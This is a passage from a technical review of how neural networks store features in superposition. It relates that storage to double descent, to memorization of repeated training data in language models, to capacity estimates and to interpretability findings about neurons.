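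Together, these trends can produce double descent. A very small network cannot memorize all its training examples, so it partly learns the rule to reduce its loss. A larger network can memorize them all, so it can reduce its loss without the rule. In a still larger network, the critical dataset size is below T, so the network learns the rule instead of memorizing.

With 2,600 training examples, accuracy on new sums fell to zero at widths between 24 and 40 and recovered in wider networks. With 3,000 examples, accuracy dipped less, at widths between 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it did not dip. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip. When they replaced a + b with (a + b)², accuracy with 3,000 examples fell to zero at a width of 24.

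These dips are hard to explain with residual errors. The training answers were all correct, and a network of width 32 can represent the rule almost perfectly, as its results with 4,000 examples show. Competition between circuits therefore looks like a separate cause of double descent. However, Huang and colleagues inferred which circuit dominated from the accuracy on new sums, without examining the networks' weights, and they tested only tasks with an exact rule.

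### Which explanation fits the toy autoencoder

The accounts differ in what they predict about the peak.

| | Regression | Competing circuits | Superposition in the toy autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where test error peaks | Where the model can only just fit the data | Where memorizing everything is possible and cheaper than the rule | Between storing examples and storing features |
| What moves the peak | The numbers of parameters and examples | Network size, dataset size and the difficulty of the rule | How often each feature appears, but not weight decay |
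| Whether noise is needed | Residual errors, random or not | No | No, but compression causes residual errors |
| Representation on the two sides | No change of kind | A memorizing circuit or a generalizing one | A polygon of examples or a pentagon of features |

The position of the toy bump fits the regression account better than one might expect. Take the hidden vectors of the training examples as given. For each feature, the network can then adjust m + 1 numbers, the m entries of the feature's direction and its bias. Every example that contains the feature requires a specific output, which gives one equation. In all other examples the output should be zero, and because of the ReLU any negative reading will do. A feature appears in about T(1 − S) examples, so there are as many equations as adjustable numbers when

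T(1 − S) = m + 1

With m = 2 and S = 0.999, this happens at 3,000 examples, within the middle regime that Henighan and colleagues found. As in Jermyn's tests, the formula depends on how often each feature appears and not on weight decay. It is only a rough estimate, because the feature directions also determine the hidden vectors and the negative readings add constraints. It predicts that the bump moves to larger datasets as m grows, which is easy to check.

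A bottleneck can produce double descent even if it isn't learned. Bach proved this in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections* for linear models that receive only a random compression of their inputs. Because the compression is random rather than learned, it cannot switch from storing examples to storing features.

The weight norm is evidence against a simple regression account of double descent. In the random-feature models it peaked together with the test error, but in the toy autoencoder it peaked at about 30 examples and fell throughout the middle regime. The limited training schedule may partly explain this difference.

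Nothing in the regression account corresponds to the later finding that, with better optimization, memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. With that many examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times, far more than the three times in the estimate. A choice between two solutions with different training losses is more like the competition between circuits. The bump and the switch quite possibly have different causes, with unstable fitting raising the test loss and competition determining what the network stores.

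The simplest way to find out would be to measure test loss in the better-optimized networks. If the bump stayed at a few thousand examples while the switch moved to 500,000, the switch could not be its cause. If both moved together, that would be evidence against the regression account.

Another test would remove the residual errors by training a network on the outputs of a fixed network with two hidden dimensions. Both would have the same design, so the trained network could match the outputs exactly. If the regression account is right, there should be no bump. If the bump disappeared while small datasets still produced polygons of examples, storing examples would not be enough to cause the bump.

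Recent theory has treated superposition and double descent separately, and no published derivation seems to cover features in superposition together with a finite dataset. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses a close relative of the toy autoencoder, but it calculates the average loss over all possible inputs, so there is no finite training set for the model to memorize. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) derives double descent as a phase transition in the training process, without considering how a network stores features. It calculates critical exponents, which usually describe continuous transitions, whereas Anthropic compared the switch in the toy autoencoder to the abrupt freezing of water.

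## Memorization and double descent in language models

If language models memorize text the way the toy autoencoder stores training examples, each memorized text should have its own direction in the activation space of some layer. These directions should overlap, because a model can memorize far more texts than a layer has dimensions. Memorizing should take capacity away from general features, so a model that memorizes more should get worse at other things. Whether a model stores examples or features should depend on how often the features recur in its training data. The toy model switched from storing examples to storing features when each feature had appeared about ten times.

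Unlike the autoencoder, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. To recite a passage, it must make a long run of correct predictions, which it could store as many small associations rather than as a single direction for the whole passage.

### Repeating a small share of the data

The earliest evidence from language models predates the toy experiments on memorization. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained transformer language models on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90% of these tokens appeared only once, and the other 10% came from a small set of texts repeated many times. Because the share stayed at 10%, a smaller set meant more repeats, for example 100 million tokens repeated 100 times or 10 million repeated 1,000 times. The test text contained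 none of the repeated data.

Repeating texts a few times or a very large number of times did little harm, but repeating them an intermediate number of times did severe damage. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 100 million tokens 100 times did almost as badly on new text as a normal model with 340 million parameters. The damage peaked when the model was just able to memorize the repeated texts and its loss on them approached zero. When repeated texts made up 90% of the training data, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, test loss had a long plateau instead of the rise.

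Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and perfectly memorized text has a loss of zero. If memorizing the repeated 10% costs the model half its effective size, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is still slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorizing despite that drawback. Memorizing a very small set of texts needs little capacity and does little harm. The model can't memorize a very large set because it lacks the capacity and doesn't see the texts repeated often enough.

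Their own fits suggest that the damage probably depends on how many times a model sees each text, as well as on the model's capacity and the size of the repeated set. They estimated the range of repeats that causes at least half of the maximum damage, and both ends of this range are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of model size. At a fixed share of repeated data, a set ten times larger is repeated a tenth as often, and according to the fits, the damage then moves to models 60 to 100 times larger. If the damage occurred whenever the set filled a certain fraction of a model's capacity, and capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would move to models only ten times larger.

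### Damage to copying

Repeated training data harmed some abilities much more than others. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying, a general skill that works for any text, on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied as badly as normal models a third of their size, although their overall test loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. Attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help to copy whatever followed it. A score for how well attention heads find the right earlier token fell to the level of a model about a third smaller on average.

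The damage is easy to see in a one-layer model. The Harry Potter paragraph mentions the Potters several times, so a model can complete the name by copying. At the last three mentions, a normal model gave over 97% probability to the correct ending after "Pot", while a model trained with 10% repeated data gave it less than 4%.

This is good evidence that memorizing competes with general abilities, because the experimenters varied the repeated data while keeping the total amount of training fixed. It is weaker evidence about superposition, because memorized texts could either displace the copying circuits or leave them in place and interfere with them. In a two-layer model, Hernandez and colleagues investigated whether the induction head had become less active or other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear evidence of either.

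Another experiment slightly favours displacement. A model that had seen 90% repeated data was trained further on Python code. It soon forgot most of the repeated texts but remained much worse than a normal model for several billion tokens. If the texts had only interfered with intact circuits, the model should have recovered faster once it forgot them. However, Python differs so much from the original text that the model also had much to relearn for other reasons.

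Hernandez and colleagues did not examine how their models represented the repeated texts, and they left it to future work to measure how many parameters the models used for memorizing.

### How many bits a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) provides a way to measure capacity. Its authors trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token of this kind contains 11 bits of information and a sequence contains 704. No general rule can predict the tokens, so any success on the training sequences comes from memory. If a trained model gives sequence x the probability p(x), it has stored

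704 + log₂ p(x) bits

about that sequence. The total over all sequences rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage.

Other experiments found lower values. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary sequences, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives 0.78 for random labels. Differences in training probably explain part of the gap. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained on a million sequences saw each one about 2,000 times. Nguyen and colleagues made some sequences much more common than others, and their 12-layer models saw the rarest ones only about 40 times. All three studies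 found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but none of their values applies to transformers in general.

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the repeated texts used "a large fraction" of the model's capacity, and these estimates can be used to check that explanation. At 2.0 nats per token, the 100 million repeated tokens contain about 290 million bits. A model with 800 million parameters could store ten times as much at 3.6 bits per parameter, but only 400 to 800 million bits at the rates that Nguyen and colleagues found. Whether the explanation holds therefore depends on how efficiently the model could store the texts in 100 repeats.

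Capacity measurements also help show whether a network can store each memorized text separately. One of the 2025 models had eight layers, 256 dimensions and a capacity of 25 million bits, which is enough for about 36,000 random sequences, or about 140 per dimension. Transformers usually have four times as many neurons as dimensions in each layer's MLP (the part that processes each token separately), which would give this model 8,192 neurons, too few to have one for each sequence. If every sequence has its own direction, these directions must overlap heavily, but the model could also reach the same capacity by storing sequences in pieces.

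### Comparing the thresholds

For real text, the 2025 study used deduplicated web pages and estimated their information content with a reference model. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. The study suggests that the loss may fall because a model that can no longer memorize each text separately has to share information between texts, which leads it to generalize.

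They report the same double descent for random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. On new random strings, no model can do better than guessing, so the second descent can only mean that the model has stopped making confident wrong predictions. A fall in test loss after the capacity threshold is therefore not enough to show that a model has switched from storing examples to representing features.

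This threshold is in bits, while the threshold in the toy model is in appearances per feature. A rough calculation shows that they can be almost the same thing. The toy autoencoder has n(m + 1) adjustable numbers, and specifying which features are active in an example takes about n(1 − S)log₂(e/(1 − S)) bits, where e is 2.718. If each adjustable number stores 3.6 bits, the network is full when

T(1 − S) = 3.6(m + 1) / log₂(e/(1 − S))

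The left side is the average number of times each feature appears, and the right side changes only slowly with sparsity. With m = 2 and S = 0.999, the network is full at about 950 examples, or roughly one appearance per feature. This falls within the middle regime that Henighan and colleagues found. The calculation ignores the strengths of the features and takes its constant from transformers, so only the order of magnitude is informative.

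Jermyn's finding that the switch depends on how often features appear is therefore compatible with a capacity limit, though the finding that weight decay has no effect is still evidence against such a limit. With better optimization, memorizing also gave the lowest training loss on datasets up to 500 times larger than this estimate. A network can benefit from memorizing part of its dataset without storing all of it.

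A larger language-model training set contains more bits and also repeats each pattern more often, so the 2025 experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. An experiment with artificial text could distinguish between them by varying how often patterns recur while keeping the total information fixed.

### Rare patterns and repeated passes

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, measured the effect of recurrence more directly. They gave a transformer an extra table with a learned vector for each context (a recent pair or triple of tokens). When the model trained on the same text again, its training loss kept falling, but its loss on new text stopped improving or got worse. The gap between the two losses jumped at the start of each pass, but it stayed small in a model without the table.

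Rare contexts contributed most of the extra gap. For pairs of tokens, the gap fell roughly as F^(−0.25), where F is the number of times the context occurs in the training text. At 1,000 occurrences it was still about 18% of its size at one occurrence. The decline was gradual, unlike the toy model's switch after about ten appearances. Yu and colleagues attribute this pattern to continuations that are missing from the training text. If a pair of tokens occurs only twice, at most two of the tokens that could follow it appear in the text, and each repeat of the text lowers the probability that the model assigns to any others.

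They also found that contexts hardly affected one another. From the second pass on, they removed the training signal for a random 2% of three-token contexts. The gap for these contexts grew by only 0.007 nats during the second pass, compared with about 1.0 nats for similar contexts that kept their training signal. Larger tables generally widened the gap, while a larger training set narrowed it, partly because more contexts had to share each row of the table.

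Memorization was therefore strongest when each context had a place almost to itself. A network can overfit without much superposition, as Zhang and colleagues' denoising autoencoder also showed. The finding fits the suggestion that forced sharing helps a model generalize. But the table is an unusual addition, and the researchers chose a design that keeps contexts apart.

How many repeats a model needs to memorize something also depends on what it has already learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, then replaced them all with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The sequences shared no patterns that could have helped, so the model must have become better at memorizing in general. Jermyn's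 rule for when a repeated example is worth storing doesn't account for this, because it compares the benefits of different solutions, not how quickly training finds them.

### Weights that few inputs share

If each memorized text relies on something different and general abilities rely on something shared, it should be possible to remove one without the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this at Goodfire in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights change in a given direction. For a single memorized text, the curvature is high in some directions because small changes to the weights can destroy an exact memory.

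Averaged over many texts, however, curvature should be high for general mechanisms and low for memories specific to one text. If one passage out of 10,000 has a curvature of 100 in a direction that no other passage uses, the average curvature in that direction is 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction in which every passage has a curvature of 1.

Merullo and colleagues split each MLP weight matrix into components and estimated the average curvature of each from two matrices, one describing how the layer's input activations vary and the other describing the gradients at its output. If vⱼ is an eigenvector of the first matrix with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ is an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue λᵢ, the component uᵢvⱼᵀ has an average curvature of about λᵢμⱼ. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

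They edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The table compares their method with two others. Balanced Subnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. The singular value edit removes the directions in which a weight matrix has the least effect, without using curvature. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

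| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Exact recitation is a fragile measure. Each passage in this test has 48 tokens to recite, so a model that got each token right 93% of the time would recite only 3% of passages perfectly. The quotations are better evidence because the model has to recite only eight tokens.

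The edit affected other abilities unequally. The model's scores were 95% to 106% of their original values on logical reasoning, 74% to 86% on questions that require recalling facts, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. On one arithmetic problem, it wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and rarely mentioned facts also depend on specialized weights.

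The result was cleaner in a vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained on ImageNet with random labels for 10% of the images. The edit reduced the share of these labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images after the edit, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Memorization therefore does not always destroy general features. This network had evidently kept features that could classify the mislabelled images, but the memorized labels had overridden them.

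These experiments support a distinction between weights that many inputs share and weights that matter for few inputs. But in the language model, the singular value edit worked about as well as the curvature edit, so the latter's success is not strong evidence that curvature identifies memories. The edits also remove many components at once and affect many texts, so they do not show that each text has a direction or how much the directions of two texts overlap. Components of a weight matrix are also different from directions in activation space, although the two are related.

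### Particular neurons or the whole network

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that recite particular texts. According to *Guess or Recall?*, a 2025 study of memorization, Stoehr and colleagues linked recitation to one attention head in the lower layers, while Menta and colleagues reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers. Huang, Yang and Potts found that certain tokens in a prompt act as triggers, each of which helps produce some of the tokens that follow. The model produces the rest through ordinary language modeling, so on this view a memorized paragraph has no single location in the network.

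Circuit studies also find that several parts of a model contribute to recitation. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found that circuits that start a recitation can also continue it, while some circuits can only continue one already under way. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) hypothesizes that early layers establish what is needed for exact recall and later layers turn it into output. This could explain why interventions in very different layers disrupt recitation.

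Removing the neurons that contribute most to one memorized text often affects the recall of others, according to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025). Overlap between the texts' activations would explain this, but so would the removal of neurons needed to recite any memorized text. A better test would check whether the most affected texts are those whose activations have the largest inner products with the original text's activations.

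In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for interference during training instead. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved checkpoints. For each memorized text, they used a cosine to measure whether a training step on other data would raise or lower the loss on that text. A negative cosine means the step would raise the loss.

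For memorized texts that occurred more than five times in the training data, the cosine became increasingly negative. Other training kept partly erasing these texts, which would explain why the model needed to see them so often. For those that occurred at most five times, the average cosine was close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that these rare texts occupy a part of weight space roughly orthogonal to the rest of training.

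Orthogonality alone cannot explain why the model memorized the rare texts, because the cosine was also close to zero for texts it had not memorized. In a model with a billion weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so a value near zero is expected by default. The groups differed more clearly in how directly a training step on a text lowered the loss on that same text. On this second measure, the average cosine was about 0.25 for rare memorized texts, 0.3 to 0.4 for repeated texts and 0.18 for texts the model did not memorize. The negative values for repeated texts on the first measure are better evidence of interference, but this interference is between changes to the weights and may not correspond to overlapping directions in any layer.

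### Memorizing pairs of names

A very small task shows that a network can memorize items without giving each one a direction. Given a first name and a last name, the network has to recognize whether they belong to the same famous athlete. It should answer yes to "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" and no to "Peyton Ruth".

Six neurons are enough for eight athletes. Give each athlete a different three-digit binary code. For each digit, one neuron represents the athletes with a 0 and another represents those with a 1. Each neuron computes

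ReLU(a + b − 1)

where a is 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for the last name. A correct pair activates three neurons. In a mismatched pair, the two codes differ in at least one digit, so at most two neurons are active, and a threshold of 2.5 separates the two cases.

This solution uses superposition. Each neuron helps represent four athletes, and the eight athletes have different but overlapping activation patterns in six dimensions. The number of neurons needed is twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of athletes, so 64 athletes need only 12 neurons.

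Researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task and found that a few neurons worked this way. The others formed pairs that used a different method. Suppose "Babe" scores 1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" scores 2 and "Manning" −2. If s is the sum of the two scores in the input, the two neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). For a correct pair of names, s is zero and neither neuron is active. For "Peyton Ruth", s is 1, and the active neuron signals a mismatch. With enough numerical precision, two neurons can memorize any number of name pairs this way, as long as no name occurs in more than one pair.

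In this method, all the memorized pairs produce exactly the same activations, so none of them has its own direction. Perfect memorization is therefore not evidence of datapoint features. But the shared activations don't distinguish one memorized athlete from another, and a language model has to identify a passage to continue it from memory. The overlapping codes are probably the better model for recitation, at least at the point where the network identifies the text.

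### Looking for a text's own direction

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to testing whether a transformer identifies sequences by direction. They gave one-layer models 1,000 random sequences that were not in the training data and recorded activations at 25 positions in each. They then used a linear classifier to identify each sequence from the activations. The classifier was more than 80% accurate from early in training when it used the output of the attention heads, but its accuracy on the MLP output never reached 50% and eventually declined.

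Nguyen and colleagues also tested where the models store the content. After the change to new sequences, a model could no longer recall the original ones. They then restored the MLP weights from before the change and kept the newer attention weights. The combined model recalled the original sequences with above-chance accuracy. Attention thus seems to encode which sequence the model is reading, and the MLP seems to use this code to look up the next bit.

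A code that a linear classifier can read resembles a direction for each sequence. But the models had never seen these 1,000 sequences, so the codes did not come from memorizing them. In the toy autoencoder, by contrast, an example gets its place on the polygon because the network has memorized it. A closer test would compare the codes of memorized and new sequences and measure the inner products between them.

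SAEs provide little evidence about memorized texts in larger models. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens activated 76% of the SAE features in one layer of GPT-2. Most features in that layer responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, so they are not specific to individual passages.

An SAE might miss the direction of a memorized passage even if the model has one. If the passage occurs only a few times in the SAE's training text, or not at all, learning a direction for it would barely reduce the SAE's average error. Researchers could train an SAE on text that repeats known memorized passages many times and look for features that respond to only one of them. No published study seems to have done this.

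### When a small network stops memorizing

Bereska and colleagues used their count of effective features to follow a network through grokking. The network had 48 hidden neurons and learned to add numbers modulo 53 from 40% of the 2,809 possible sums. The count fell sharply just as the network began to get new sums right. Over training, the count correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity that does not use an SAE.

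The drop is in the direction the toy account predicts, since a network that switches from storing many examples to using a general rule should need fewer features. Bereska and colleagues interpret the earlier features as a lookup table in superposition. The count cannot confirm this because it does not measure what each feature responds to or how much the features overlap. If they used their standard SAE size, the SAE had only 192 directions for about 1,120 training sums, so it could not have found a separate direction for each one. The count would also fall in a network without superposition that replaced many special cases with a simple rule.

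Other results from Bereska and colleagues make the role of superposition less certain. When they compressed networks that sort or reverse short sequences, the networks never had more effective features than neurons, and they stopped working if compressed too far. The grokking result also comes from a single training run, and Bereska and colleagues call it exploratory. It shows that counting effective features can detect the change from memorizing to generalizing in one network. The experiment would be worth repeating with an SAE large enough to give each training example its own direction.

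### Which predictions researchers have tested

The table lists the four predictions, together with the further claim that switching from examples to features causes double descent.

| Prediction | Tested in larger networks? | What a better test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing takes capacity from general abilities | Directly for performance, but not for the features behind it | A comparison of general features with and without repeated texts |
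| Recurrence determines whether a model stores examples or features | Indirectly, through dataset size and the frequency of contexts | Varied recurrence with a fixed amount of information |
| The directions of memorized texts overlap | Indirectly, through capacity, forgetting and the removal of neurons | Inner products between the directions of known memorized texts |
| Each memorized text has its own direction | Not for memorized texts, only for the identity of new random sequences | Removal of one direction, to see whether the model forgets only that text |
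| The switch from examples to features causes double descent | Not at all | Measurements of both kinds of feature on either side of the peak |

The models that Hernandez and colleagues trained would suit most of these tests, because the experimenters know exactly which texts were repeated, they can train a matching model without those texts, and the peak in test loss is large. They could look for a direction for each repeated text before, at and after the peak, and check whether the features used for copying weaken as those directions appear.

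## Whether large networks store features as the toy models do

The toy explanations of attacks and memorization apply to a large network only if it also holds sparse features in overlapping directions.

### More outputs than dimensions

The output layers of many networks have many more directions than dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, has 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues give a more extreme case, the language model Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions. Some of these output directions must overlap, and some pairs must overlap more than others. This uneven overlap is the kind that can harm a linear classifier. It is unavoidable because, in m dimensions, at most m + 1 distinct vectors of equal length can all have the same inner product with one another. For ResNet-18, that limit is 513.

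The overlaps can still be small. For n evenly spread unit vectors in m dimensions, the average squared inner product is (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). With such a spread, a typical inner product would be about 0.03 for ResNet-18's classes and 0.015 for Llama's tokens.

This count does not establish superposition in the full sense, which also requires that a decoder can recover each feature's strength. Llama can predict the likely next tokens without 128,000 separately recoverable strengths. The count also leaves out the intermediate layers, where the number of features is unknown.

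For those layers, researchers have mostly relied on SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million learned directions, while Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer model had used at most about 131,000. But experimenters choose an SAE's size, a larger SAE can split one feature into several, and almost two thirds of the 34 million directions were never active in a large sample of text. So although the growth of SAEs suggests that large models represent many things, it is weak evidence about how many directions the models use.

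### Overlap between token directions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) made a more quantitative case in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapting the toy autoencoder to study why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. In one set of experiments, feature i was active with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made rare features rarer. They controlled superposition by changing the weight decay, not the data. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features almost to zero, which gave weak superposition. Negative weight decay pushed every vector towards length 1, so the network represented all the features with overlapping vectors.

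With weak superposition, the loss came from the features the network ignored, and when α was above 1, the loss fell with width roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With strong superposition, the loss came mainly from squared overlaps and fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies. Tokens in natural text have an α close to 1, so a language model with weak superposition should gain little from extra width, while one with strong superposition should roughly halve this part of its loss when its width doubles.

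To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language model head, the final matrix that turns activations into token scores. They scaled the directions to length 1 and averaged the squared inner products between them. In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, this average fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the dimension of the activations. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91.

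The overlap measurement is weak evidence by itself. The squared inner product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions also averages 1/m, so an untrained language model head would give the same result. Scaling the directions to length 1 also hides how strongly a model represents each token, though Liu and colleagues examined the lengths separately before concluding that the models use superposition.

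The exponent of 0.91 is more informative, because weak superposition predicts a much slower fall in loss. But wider models usually have more layers, so Liu and colleagues cannot separate the effects of width and depth. They also mention a rival model in which the loss falls as 1/m because many parts of a network do the same task and their errors average out. They think this model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

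In the toy networks, stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width, and Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition in language models. If they are right, a defence against adversarial examples that removes the overlap between features will usually make a model worse at its ordinary task.

### When interference helps

Real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that the toy autoencoder keeps correlated features at right angles if it has room. With less room, it places them close together, and with still less, it merges them into a single direction.

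In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with real text. They took blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and recorded, as a list of zeros and ones, which of 10,000 common words each block contained. The toy autoencoder had to reconstruct these lists from far fewer dimensions.

A case with two words shows how interference can help. Suppose the words always occur together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. When both are present, each word's reading gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from interference by the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. More generally, if the data vary along at most m directions, a linear decoder can reconstruct every feature perfectly. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition.

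The trained networks did something similar. "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", and the directions of the months formed a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance in the month features. The networks reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input, but other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias still suppressed "Beatles" in similar texts that did not mention it.

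Most words needed a nonlinear decoder. In one network with 800 dimensions, 4,073 words needed one, while 522 of the most frequent words were in linear superposition.

By contrast, ideal linear superposition does not make a network more vulnerable to attacks. The overlap matrix WᵀW is then a projection P, and the squared entries in row i of P add up to Pᵢᵢ, which is at most 1. The best attack of length ε therefore changes an output by at most ε, no more than if the feature had a dimension to itself. In the two-word example, it changes the output by 0.71ε. Features per dimension is also exactly 1 for such a network, so this measure would show no superposition even though the network has more features than dimensions.

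An attacker can still break the correlation by using an input that contains only one of the two words. The network then gives both words a reading of 0.5, even though one is absent. The risk in this case comes from combinations missing from the training data, and the total amount of overlap is a poor guide to it.

Correlations between features also reverse the effect of weight decay. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, where features were independent, weight decay reduced superposition because dropping features was the easiest way to shrink the weights. Prieto and colleagues found that it encouraged linear superposition when features were correlated, because correlated features can share directions with small weights.

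Correlations matter for memorization too. Henighan and colleagues used examples that hardly overlapped, but natural texts share words and subjects. A network could reconstruct a memorized text partly from features it shares with other texts, as in the "Beatles" example. That would make it hard to isolate the part of the activation specific to the memorized text.

### Features without a direction of their own

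Some features record a quantity rather than whether something is present. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous US cities to tell the direction from one city to another. A linear decoder could read the map coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, explaining 98% of the variance. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the embedding that held the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part.

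The 1,000 cities can be described as 1,000 separate features stored in very few dimensions, or as points located by two features, their coordinates, which can be at right angles. The same ambiguity arises for the network that adds numbers with waves. The choice of description affects how one explains an adversarial attack, because a small shift in a coordinate can change the network's answer without any interference between coordinates.

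*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions whether directions are the right units at all. Researchers add steering vectors to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one that steered the model towards a different task at each of four lengths. If a direction stood for one feature, a longer vector should only mean more of that feature. In another experiment, two vectors that each worked for one task steered the model towards an unrelated task when added together.

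Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they don't show that a model's ordinary features behave this way. But attackers also search for unusual changes, and an attack that relied on such nonlinear effects would not follow the inner products between features.

Networks also tend to use fewer dimensions than they have. In Stevinson and colleagues' weight-decay experiment, as few as six directions accounted for 95% of the variance in a vision transformer with 384 dimensions. Fitting the same number of features into fewer dimensions forces the features to overlap more.

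But variance is a poor guide to the number of features. A feature that has strength 1 in half of all inputs and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.25, while one that has strength 1 in only a thousandth of inputs has a variance of about 0.001. If a layer held six of the common features and 79 of the rare ones, all at right angles to one another, the six would account for 95% of the variance. A layer with a low effective rank may therefore have features that overlap severely or features that don't overlap at all.

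### Neurons with one main job

Several studies from 2026 suggest that polysemantic neurons are less common than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, makes the boldest claim. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

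Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and bases the figures on preliminary audits. The figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as ordinary growth to cover related inputs, though someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic.

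The essay also disputes the original evidence from image classifiers. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early classifier, were easy to interpret, and Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture. In an improved version of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

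*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function, but Tigges and colleagues describe some as genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features.

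Sparsity varies a great deal between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest needed 21.5%, both far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept.

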